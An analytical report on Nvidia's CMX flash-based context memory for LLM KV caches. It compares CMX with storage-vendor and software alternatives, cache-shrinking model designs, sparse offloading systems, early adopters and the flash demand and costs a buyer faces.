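The Chinese company Moonshot runs the public API for its Kimi AI service on Mooncake. It reports a cache hit rate above 90 per cent for coding with Kimi K3, and charges \$0.30 per million input tokens found in the cache and \$3.00 per million for the rest. A commercial service for one of the largest open-weight models can therefore achieve a high hit rate without CMX, though the hit rate doesn't show how much hardware Moonshot needs.

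Both programs use the servers' own CPUs. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) describes how the host CPU copies data from the GPU into a buffer in host memory and then sends it by RDMA. The copy uses CPU time and memory bandwidth. The Mooncake paper mentions GPUDirect, Nvidia's method for letting network adapters access GPU memory directly, so the copy may not always be necessary.

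### Storage vendors and Nvidia's reply

Some storage companies sold KV cache products before Nvidia announced CMX, and they have an interest in how customers see CMX. WEKA's Augmented Memory Grid extends GPU memory with flash storage and runs on standard GPU servers. In *Demystifying the BlueField-4 & Inference Context Memory Storage Announcement*, Fox presents CMX as confirmation that WEKA was right about the need for shared context memory, and says customers can start with WEKA's product now and add BlueField-4 later.

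Fox argues that a context store needs both speed and capacity, because faster memory stops helping once the cache no longer fits. This is a fair point, but large flash enclosures also need both. He describes a BlueField-4 with a box of 32 drives that could hold up to 8 petabytes. At 800 gigabits per second, reading the whole box once would take 22 hours.

Fox says WEKA will recommend BlueField-4 where it is cheaper, faster and more efficient, and ordinary x86 servers where they are better value. He gives no bandwidth figures for the Augmented Memory Grid that would help a customer choose between them.

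VAST Data sells storage software that runs with or without BlueField-4. In a discussion at an event run by the server maker Supermicro, VAST's Anat Heilper said the software helps customers manage and protect their data (Gayton, 2026, *AI inference gets a new tier as context windows grow*). Nvidia considers much of this protection a waste for KV cache, but a company that wants one system for its cache and its permanent records may still find it useful.

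Nvidia argues that dedicated hardware is worthwhile because BlueField-4 saves power and takes work off the server's CPU. The CPU saving is plausible, especially for agents, whose tools also need CPU time. The power saving is harder to assess because Nvidia has not published a comparison with a product like WEKA's or VAST's doing the same job. Part of the power saving comes from skipping replication and background checks, which software on standard servers could also skip.

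### How models reduce their caches

Model developers have four main ways to reduce the resources the KV cache needs. They can compress the cache, read only part of it, omit it from most layers, or store each number in fewer bits.

| Method | Model | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed attention | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90% less cache than DeepSeek-V3.2 at a million tokens, partly due to 8-bit storage |
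| Sparse attention | DeepSeek-V3.2 | reads 98% fewer entries per step at 128,000 tokens, but stores all of them |
| Few attention layers | Kimi K3 | 74% less cache per token than if every layer had one |
| 4-bit cache | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | nearly half the main cache of the same design in 8 bits |

#### Compressed attention

DeepSeek-V3 already compresses the keys and values of each token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a successor that also combines the cache entries of neighbouring tokens. Some layers merge every four tokens into one entry, using weights learned in training, and then select the most relevant entries. Other layers merge every 128 tokens into one entry and use all the entries. Every layer also keeps the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, since recent text tends to matter most. At a million tokens, the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash needs a cache 7 per cent the size of DeepSeek-V3.2's.

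#### Sparse attention

Sparse attention saves computation and memory reads, but it doesn't by itself shrink the stored cache. DeepSeek-V3.2 reads at most 2,048 tokens at each step, yet its main cache is as large per token as DeepSeek-V3's, and its indexer needs some additional data.

#### Few attention layers

Hybrid models use linear attention in most of their layers. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) explains the type that Kimi K3 also uses. For each new token, the layer looks up what its fixed-size state already contains under the token's key and writes the difference between that and the new value. It also lets old information fade.

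SGLang's *Kimi K3* reports that 24 of the model's 93 layers have a cache that grows with context length. These layers take about 27 kilobytes per token, compared with 105 kilobytes if all 93 had a growing cache. The other layers' states take 54 megabytes on each of eight GPUs, or 432 megabytes in total, regardless of context length.

A smaller store doesn't necessarily mean less writing. A coding agent's median run adds 1,089 tokens, which take up about 30 megabytes of Kimi K3's growing cache. Saving the states after every run would add 432 megabytes of writing, about 14 times as much as the tokens' cache entries. The system can avoid most of this extra writing by saving the states less often and recomputing the tokens since the last save.

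Nvidia itself develops models that need little cache. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) explains that these models use only a few attention layers partly because their Mamba-2 layers need a constant amount of memory. In Nemotron 3 Nano, 6 of 52 layers have a cache that grows with the context, each with two KV heads of dimension 128, according to *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026). At 2 bytes per number, the cache takes up 6,144 bytes per token, about a twentieth as much as that of Llama 3.1 8B. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a larger model that uses the same approach and accepts up to a million tokens.

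#### 4-bit caches

A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so a model usually stores a shared scale for each small group of numbers. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses one 8-bit scale for every 16 numbers in its main cache, which brings the average to 4.5 bits per number. DeepSeek trained the model to tolerate the lower precision but left the cache for the most recent tokens at 8 bits because it was more sensitive to rounding.

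Nvidia also uses 4-bit and mixed formats for the weights and caches of its latest models. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that the quantized Super model kept a median of 99.62 per cent of the 16-bit version's accuracy across 36 benchmarks. The paper doesn't give the saving for the cache separately.

#### All four together

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a cache of 890 bytes per token for the full text, about a quarter of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's. The model's design accounts for this number. Eighteen of its 40 layers form three groups, and each group shares one cache in which an entry covers two tokens. Another 20 layers share a single cache with one entry per token. The remaining two layers attend only to recent text. Each entry takes 288 bytes for the main cache and 68 for the indexer, so a token takes

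$$\left(3\times\tfrac{1}{2}+1\right)\times(288+68)=890\text{ bytes.}$$

It is less clear how much such savings reduce quality. Wang and colleagues argue that compression and fixed-size states discard information, while sparse attention keeps all of it, but they have an interest in this argument because their own system depends on sparse attention. DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash performs better than V4-Flash despite its smaller cache, but it is also nearly twice as large and was trained on more data.

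The Indic-language model built on Nemotron 3 Nano got much worse at retrieving exact details, with its score falling from 95.9 at 8,000 tokens to 14.0 at 128,000, while its score for learning from examples in the prompt rose from 59.2 to 81.7. The small cache may have caused the decline, but testing that would require a comparable model that uses full attention.

### Would small caches make CMX unnecessary?

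Smaller caches let CMX hold more sessions, but they also let every other kind of storage hold more. The next table uses the median coding-agent history of 119,000 tokens. The host memory row assumes all 864 terabytes in a pod are available for cache, and the Kimi K3 column includes one copy of the model's fixed-size states.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache for one session | 11.3 GB | 3.7 GB | 0.11 GB |
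| Loading time at 25 GB/s | 0.45 s | 0.15 s | 0.004 s |
| Sessions in the pod's host memory | 76,000 | 232,000 | 8.2 million |
| Sessions in 18.4 PB of CMX | 1.6 million | 5.0 million | 174 million |

With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a pod's host memory could hold about five times as many sessions as CMX could with GLM-5.2. An operator running that model might not need a flash tier for ordinary pauses, especially if software such as Mooncake shares the memory between servers.

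The counter-argument is that smaller caches also make saved context quicker to load, so storing it becomes more attractive. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses 8 billion parameters per token during prefill. For the example GPU that sustains $10^{16}$ operations per second, and without counting attention, loading beats recomputing above

$$B^*=\frac{890\times10^{16}}{2\times8\times10^9}\approx0.56\text{ GB per second.}$$

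The threshold for DeepSeek-V3 was 9.5 GB per second. A single ordinary SSD easily exceeds the new threshold, so a small cache gives more reason to save context but less reason to load it over a special network.

Software delays become more important instead. The example GPU could recompute all 119,000 tokens in about 0.19 seconds. If finding and scheduling the cache took 0.33 seconds, as in Ibrahim's test, loading would be slower than recomputing, even though the transfer took only 4 milliseconds.

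Demand may also grow enough to fill the space that smaller caches free up, though longer contexts alone probably won't fill it. DeepSeek's cache per token shrank by a factor of 79 between V3 in December 2024 and V4.1-Flash in September 2026. An operator that switched from one to the other would have to keep 79 times as many tokens to need as much storage as before. Context limits have grown only about eightfold, from Llama 3.1's 128,000 tokens to the million that many newer models accept, and most sessions don't reach the limit.

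Keeping caches for longer could make up much more of the difference. DeepSeek keeps the main cache of V4.1-Flash on SSDs or in host memory for at least 72 hours, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*. That is 864 times Anthropic's default of five minutes. However, most reuse comes much sooner, and in Microsoft's research agent, keeping caches for longer than an hour barely reduced recomputation.

DeepSeek's system shows that a developer can shrink the cache drastically and still want a lot of storage. The system keeps the main cache for days but moves the data for the latest 128 tokens into a small pool in host memory, where it expires within minutes. If that data is gone when a session resumes, the model approximates it by reprocessing the last 128 tokens, whereas rebuilding it exactly would require reprocessing more than 5,000. Moving this data out of long-term storage halved the amount DeepSeek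 had to keep there, which the model's design had already cut to a quarter.

Nvidia treats smaller caches and more storage as complementary. Its November post on using memory efficiently recommends 4-bit formats, host memory and CMX together. The right combination depends on how much cache the operator's model produces.

### Fetching only part of the cache

CMX returns complete blocks to faster memory before decode begins. With sparse attention, a GPU could instead leave most of the cache elsewhere and fetch only the entries it needs at each step. FlashOffloading, a November 2026 system from Wang and colleagues, does this with host memory.

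During prefill, FlashOffloading keeps the full cache in host memory and brings it to the GPU one layer at a time. The GPU has space for four layers of cache. One space always holds the first layer, and the remaining layers take turns in the other three, so the system can load a later layer and save an earlier one while the GPU computes. For GLM-5.2, which has 78 layers, this reduces the keys and values in GPU memory to about 5 per cent of their full size.

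During decode, GPU memory holds the indexer's data for the whole text and a "hot" set of recently used tokens. Most of the tokens the indexer selects are already in the hot set, and the GPU fetches the rest from host memory. For a 64,000-token request, this reduces the cache in GPU memory from 6.09 GB to 1.78 GB.

Wang and colleagues sped up this process in two ways. The system records where each token is, so the GPU can identify missing tokens as it selects them, without a separate search. The GPU then starts computing attention for the tokens it has while the others arrive. In a typical step, the system fetched about 300 missing tokens per layer for each request. This was about 27 MB across all layers, compared with 6.09 GB for the full cache.

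The next table shows the decode results for the cluster of Ascend processors. Both versions kept the prefill cache in host memory, but only one kept it there during decode.

| Context | Tokens per second, cache on processor | Tokens per second, FlashOffloading | Time per token, cache on processor | Time per token, FlashOffloading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64,000 | 3,787 | 6,358 | 16.9 ms | 30.2 ms |
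| 128,000 | 1,928 | 3,692 | 16.6 ms | 26.0 ms |
| 256,000 | 994 | 1,397 | 16.1 ms | 22.9 ms |
| 512,000 | does not fit | 661 | – | 24.2 ms |
| 1 million | does not fit | 469 | – | 34.1 ms |

The best result is 1.91 times the output, at 128,000 tokens. The system achieved this by processing six requests at once, instead of two, on each group of processors, but each user received tokens more slowly. Prefill improved by up to 1.38 times because the freed memory let the system process more new tokens together. When the system processed the same number of new tokens together, offloading made prefill slower.

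The gains may differ on a Rubin GPU, which has 288 GB of memory, more than twice the 128 GB of each Ascend chip in the test. The extra memory makes the technique less necessary, though Rubin's fast connection to the Vera CPU would suit it.

Other systems apply the same idea with different trade-offs. HiSparse, which SAC builds on, also keeps a small selection of the cache on the GPU, but Wang and colleagues found that it had to fetch more missing tokens in its usual configuration. SAC fetches exactly the entries that DeepSeek-V3.2 selects, so they seem wrong to group it with methods that often reduce a model's quality by at least 1 per cent.

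KVDrive, from Lin and colleagues, works with models that have no built-in sparse attention. It estimates which parts of the text matter and keeps in GPU memory those that recent steps used. In a test with Llama 3 8B, keeping the entries from three steps instead of none cut the data fetched per step from over 500 megabytes to under 12.5. KVDrive can also use SSDs, and its throughput was up to 1.74 times that of earlier systems. A simpler design that read the full cache from an SSD at every step was extremely slow.

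CMX could supply 27 megabytes per step in about a millisecond if the data came in one piece, but host memory or a CXL pool is much better suited to the small, scattered reads of sparse attention. These systems also use host memory for active sessions, which leaves less for paused ones, so an operator who adopts them may need flash sooner.

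## Who is building and using CMX, and what does its spread depend on?

As of December 2026, cloud companies are renting out Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPU racks, but it is unclear whether anyone is using CMX with them. Nvidia said in March that its partners would offer STX-based systems in the second half of the year, which ends in less than a month.

### What has shipped

In its results for the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia (2026) announced that the Vera Rubin NVL72 "has shipped". secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's stock-market filing, lists CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle Cloud Infrastructure (OCI) and Nebius as recipients. Kerravala (2026) reports in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that the largest clouds brought the racks into production in about a month, half the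 time the previous generation took.

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, started using a Vera Rubin cluster at CoreWeave in early September. Patrizio (2026), in *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services*, reports that Cognition measured up to 4.8 times as many tokens per second as on a GB200 NVL72. Nvidia designed CMX for work like long coding sessions, and CoreWeave is among the companies that plan to adopt it. But Cognition compared two generations of GPU rack, so the result doesn't measure what a context store would add.

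Anyone who buys a GPU rack built to Nvidia's design already has part of what CMX needs, because each compute tray contains the BlueField-4 that requests saved cache. CMX also needs flash enclosures, and there is less evidence that those have reached customers. Supermicro and Quanta showed enclosures in March, and Kioxia announced a drive for them in July. In a series of posts that month, Nvidia listed STX as one of the five kinds of rack in the Vera Rubin platform. It named early users of the GPU racks, the new Ethernet switches and the optical switches, but none for STX. A cloud company could still be running CMX without having announced it, since its customers would notice only that long sessions resume faster.

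### The eight early adopters

In March, Nvidia announced STX "With Broad Industry Adoption" in the headline and listed eight "early adopters" in the summary. Further down, it described the same companies as "planning to adopt" STX for context memory. Nvidia also stated in the legal notes that it will offer many of the products on a "when-and-if-available basis".

The next table shows each company's progress with Vera Rubin, based mostly on Nvidia's July posts. DataCenterNews reports that Nebius was also the first AI cloud to adopt the platform's Groq racks.

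| Company | Business | Progress with Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | AI cloud | GPU racks in commercial use since September |
| Crusoe | AI cloud | not mentioned in the July posts |
| IREN | AI cloud | not mentioned in the July posts |
| Lambda | AI cloud | among the first to adopt the optical switches |
| Mistral AI | model developer | adding thousands of Rubin GPUs |
| Nebius | AI cloud | first GPU rack delivered to Finland, Groq racks adopted |
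| OCI | Oracle's cloud | GPU racks running, among the first to adopt the optical switches |
| Vultr | cloud | not mentioned in the July posts |

This shows that at least CoreWeave, Nebius and OCI have the GPUs that a CMX store would serve, but none of it is a delivery of CMX.

Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure are also running Vera Rubin, but they were not among the eight. Their decisions could matter more than those of the smaller clouds, because hyperscale customers, the very largest operators, accounted for \$60.1 billion of Nvidia's \$107.6 billion in quarterly data-centre revenue. Google connects its Rubin racks with its own network, Virgo, so buying the GPUs doesn't commit a company to all of Nvidia's networking. Virgo links GPU servers to one another and doesn't rule out CMX for storage, but a company that builds its own network may well prefer to build its own context store too.

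### Who supplies what

Nvidia supplies the processors, the network and much of the software for CMX. Other companies build and sell the finished systems, which Nvidia doesn't plan to sell itself.

| Part | Suppliers |
|---|---|
| BlueField-4, Spectrum-X, DOCA, Dynamo and the reference design | Nvidia |
| Enclosures | AIC, Supermicro, Quanta |
| Storage software and complete systems | Cloudian, DDN, Dell, Everpure, Hitachi Vantara, HPE, IBM, MinIO, NetApp, Nutanix, VAST Data, WEKA |
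| SSDs | Kioxia, Micron, Samsung, Solidigm |

A single installation can therefore involve four companies. For instance, the server maker Supermicro, the software company VAST Data and the drive maker Solidigm appeared together at the August event that Gayton covered. If a session resumes slowly, the operator may have to work out which company's component is at fault.

A KV cache product from one of Nvidia's CMX partners is not necessarily a CMX system. In November, Elmeleegy listed companies that work with Nvidia on CMX and linked to announcements for several of them. Dell's dates from November 2025, before Nvidia had introduced the platform, and Everpure's and IBM's are about connecting their storage to Dynamo. Mellor reports in *DDN launches faster array HW and KV Cache SW for AI* (2026) that DDN launched a faster storage appliance and KV cache software in June. Such products can save and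 restore context, but a buyer who wants CMX has to check that the system contains BlueField-4 enclosures.

Storage companies normally earn money by protecting data, but Nvidia's main argument for CMX is that the KV cache doesn't need that protection. If Nvidia also builds basic storage functions into Dynamo, as Lockwood suspects it might, a large operator could buy enclosures from Supermicro and do without a storage company. Smaller operators will probably still pay for one, because they need someone to keep customers' data separate, replace failed drives and connect the context store to their permanent storage.

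### Nvidia's motive

Huang said at GTC that storage is "going to get pounded" once AI agents use it. Thousands of agents can open files and search databases continuously, and faster than people do. Nvidia's management also argues that the bottleneck in AI is moving from computation to context. Both claims are plausible given how agents work, but they are also a sales argument for Nvidia, which makes storage processors.

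CMX gives Nvidia more to sell. The 288 compute trays in a full pod already contain one BlueField-4 each. An STX rack adds 32 of the storage version, plus Ethernet switches, and a pod that needs full loading speed for every GPU would take five racks, or 160 more chips. But the pod's 1,152 GPUs surely bring in far more money than the storage chips.

The larger benefit for Nvidia is probably that its GPUs become more useful. A GPU that spends half its time recomputing lost context is a poor investment for the customer, and a competitor with a better storage system could exploit that. TechRadar's *AI success will be defined not by how much infrastructure organizations own*, an August article on Nvidia's view of storage, takes its headline from the argument that success depends on how productively a company uses its equipment. In principle, customers who get more from each GPU could buy fewer,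 so Nvidia must be betting that cheaper tokens will increase demand enough to more than offset this.

CMX also helps with the memory shortage. Elmeleegy writes that memory supply is tightening and prices are rising, and that Nvidia expects both to continue in the near term. Moving idle context to flash lets Nvidia offer room for more sessions without buying more HBM.

Nvidia also has a defensive motive. Kerravala has long argued that its advantage lies less in its chips than in the systems, software and supply chain around them. VAST Data's tests with AMD GPUs showed that ordinary network storage can also return saved context quickly. Operators who get used to such systems can change GPU suppliers more easily than those whose context store depends on BlueField-4 and Spectrum-X.

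### How much flash would CMX need?

Nvidia publishes revenue for Vera Rubin but not the number of GPUs it ships, so any estimate of flash demand has to start with an assumed price. *Nvidia's revenue hits \$115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates \$20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports revenue of \$20 billion for the platform's first quarter. If Nvidia earns between \$50,000 and \$100,000 per GPU, including the GPU's share of the rack, that revenue corresponds to 200,000 to 400,000 GPUs.

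At the 16 terabytes per GPU that Huang described, those GPUs would need 3.2 to 6.4 exabytes of flash (an exabyte is a million terabytes). The table extends this estimate to a full year. Its second row assumes that Rubin GPUs bring in all of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. The last column assumes one STX rack per pod with 15.36-terabyte drives, which gives each GPU only 5.1 terabytes.

| Quarterly revenue from Rubin | GPUs per quarter | Flash per year, 16 TB per GPU | Flash per year, 5.1 TB per GPU |
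|---|---|---|---|
| \$20 billion | 200,000–400,000 | 13–26 EB | 4–8 EB |
| \$107.6 billion | 1.1–2.2 million | 69–138 EB | 22–44 EB |

Flash makers ship very roughly a thousand exabytes a year, for phones and laptops as well as data centres. At Rubin's current sales, equipping every Rubin GPU with 16 terabytes would take 1 to 3 per cent of that. In the second row it would take 7 to 14 per cent, enough to affect prices, particularly as data-centre drives are only part of the total. These are upper limits, because many operators will buy Rubin GPUs without CMX.

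Drive wear could add to the demand. If the software wrote all new cache to flash, as in the earlier example, an operator would need more than two sets of drives over five years.

Flash costs little compared with the GPUs. At the 2025 price of \$0.10 per gigabyte that Shin and colleagues use, 16 terabytes cost \$1,600, about 3 per cent of the price of their \$50,000 GPU. If the price of flash tripled, that share would rise to about 10 per cent. The increase would have a greater effect on what is worth saving. In the DeepSeek-V3 example, requests would have to read back almost all of the coding agents' saved histories, instead of a third, for saving them to be worth the cost.

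More expensive GPUs would have the opposite effect, because recomputing a lost history would cost more. Shilov reports that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the fiscal year that begins in early 2027. Nvidia also expects its gross margin to fall from about 75 per cent to between 71 and 72 per cent in the current quarter, according to secwatch.observer. The shortage Elmeleegy describes is of GPU memory, but Samsung and Micron make both GPU memory and flash, and they can't expand production of everything at once. Nvidia has raised its supply commitments from \$279 billion to \$390 billion, which should help it get parts for its own products but may not help storage companies get SSDs.

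### What a buyer commits to

According to the summary of a November Nvidia post, CMX is built on BlueField-4 STX, Spectrum-X, DOCA Memos and Dynamo. Some of these are much easier to replace than others.

| Part | Openness | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| SSDs | follow the NVMe standard | drives from several makers |
| Transfer protocols | NVMe over Fabrics and RDMA are open standards | adapters and storage from other companies |
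| Dynamo, KVBM and NIXL | open source, led by Nvidia | LMCache, Mooncake |
| Spectrum-X | Ethernet with Nvidia's own traffic control | other Ethernet, possibly with slower or less even transfers |
| DOCA Memos | Nvidia's software for BlueField | a partner's storage software |
| BlueField-4 | made only by Nvidia | ordinary servers, but the result is no longer CMX |

An operator could keep the drives and replace nearly everything else, though not cheaply. The enclosures have no separate server CPU, so they are of little use without BlueField-4 and its software. An operator who no longer needed the enclosures for context could use them for other kinds of STX storage.

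Almost nothing about the data stored in CMX ties an operator to it. Companies often stay with a storage supplier because moving years of records is slow and risky, but a CMX operator can discard the stored data and install a different system, though answers would be slower for the first few hours. This makes it easier to try CMX in one pod while using other storage in the rest.

New generations of GPUs may be a bigger concern. Kerravala notes that Nvidia plans to release Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027 and its successor, Feynman, in 2028. An operator would want to use a flash enclosure for about five years. Today's enclosures will probably work with later GPU servers because the transfer protocols are open, but buyers would be wise to get a written guarantee. An old enclosure may also save less time with each faster generation of GPUs.

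In March, Nvidia gave no price for the storage processor, an enclosure or a rack. The design also includes Nvidia AI Enterprise, which Nvidia sells by subscription, and a storage company may charge extra for its own software. Nvidia also has not published the power consumption of an STX rack, although power efficiency is one of the main reasons it gives for buying one.

A buyer can still estimate roughly how much CMX is worth. At \$50,000 each, the GPUs in a full pod cost \$57.6 million. For an operator who already keeps caches for an hour, avoiding recomputation could raise GPU output by about 10 per cent at most. If CMX achieved that, it would replace \$5.8 million worth of GPUs. The flash for 18.4 petabytes would cost \$1.8 million at the 2025 price, leaving about \$4 million for the enclosures, network, software and replacement drives, not counting power. An operator who now discards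 caches after five minutes could justify a far higher price, but should first check how much of the gain it could get by filling the host memory it already owns.
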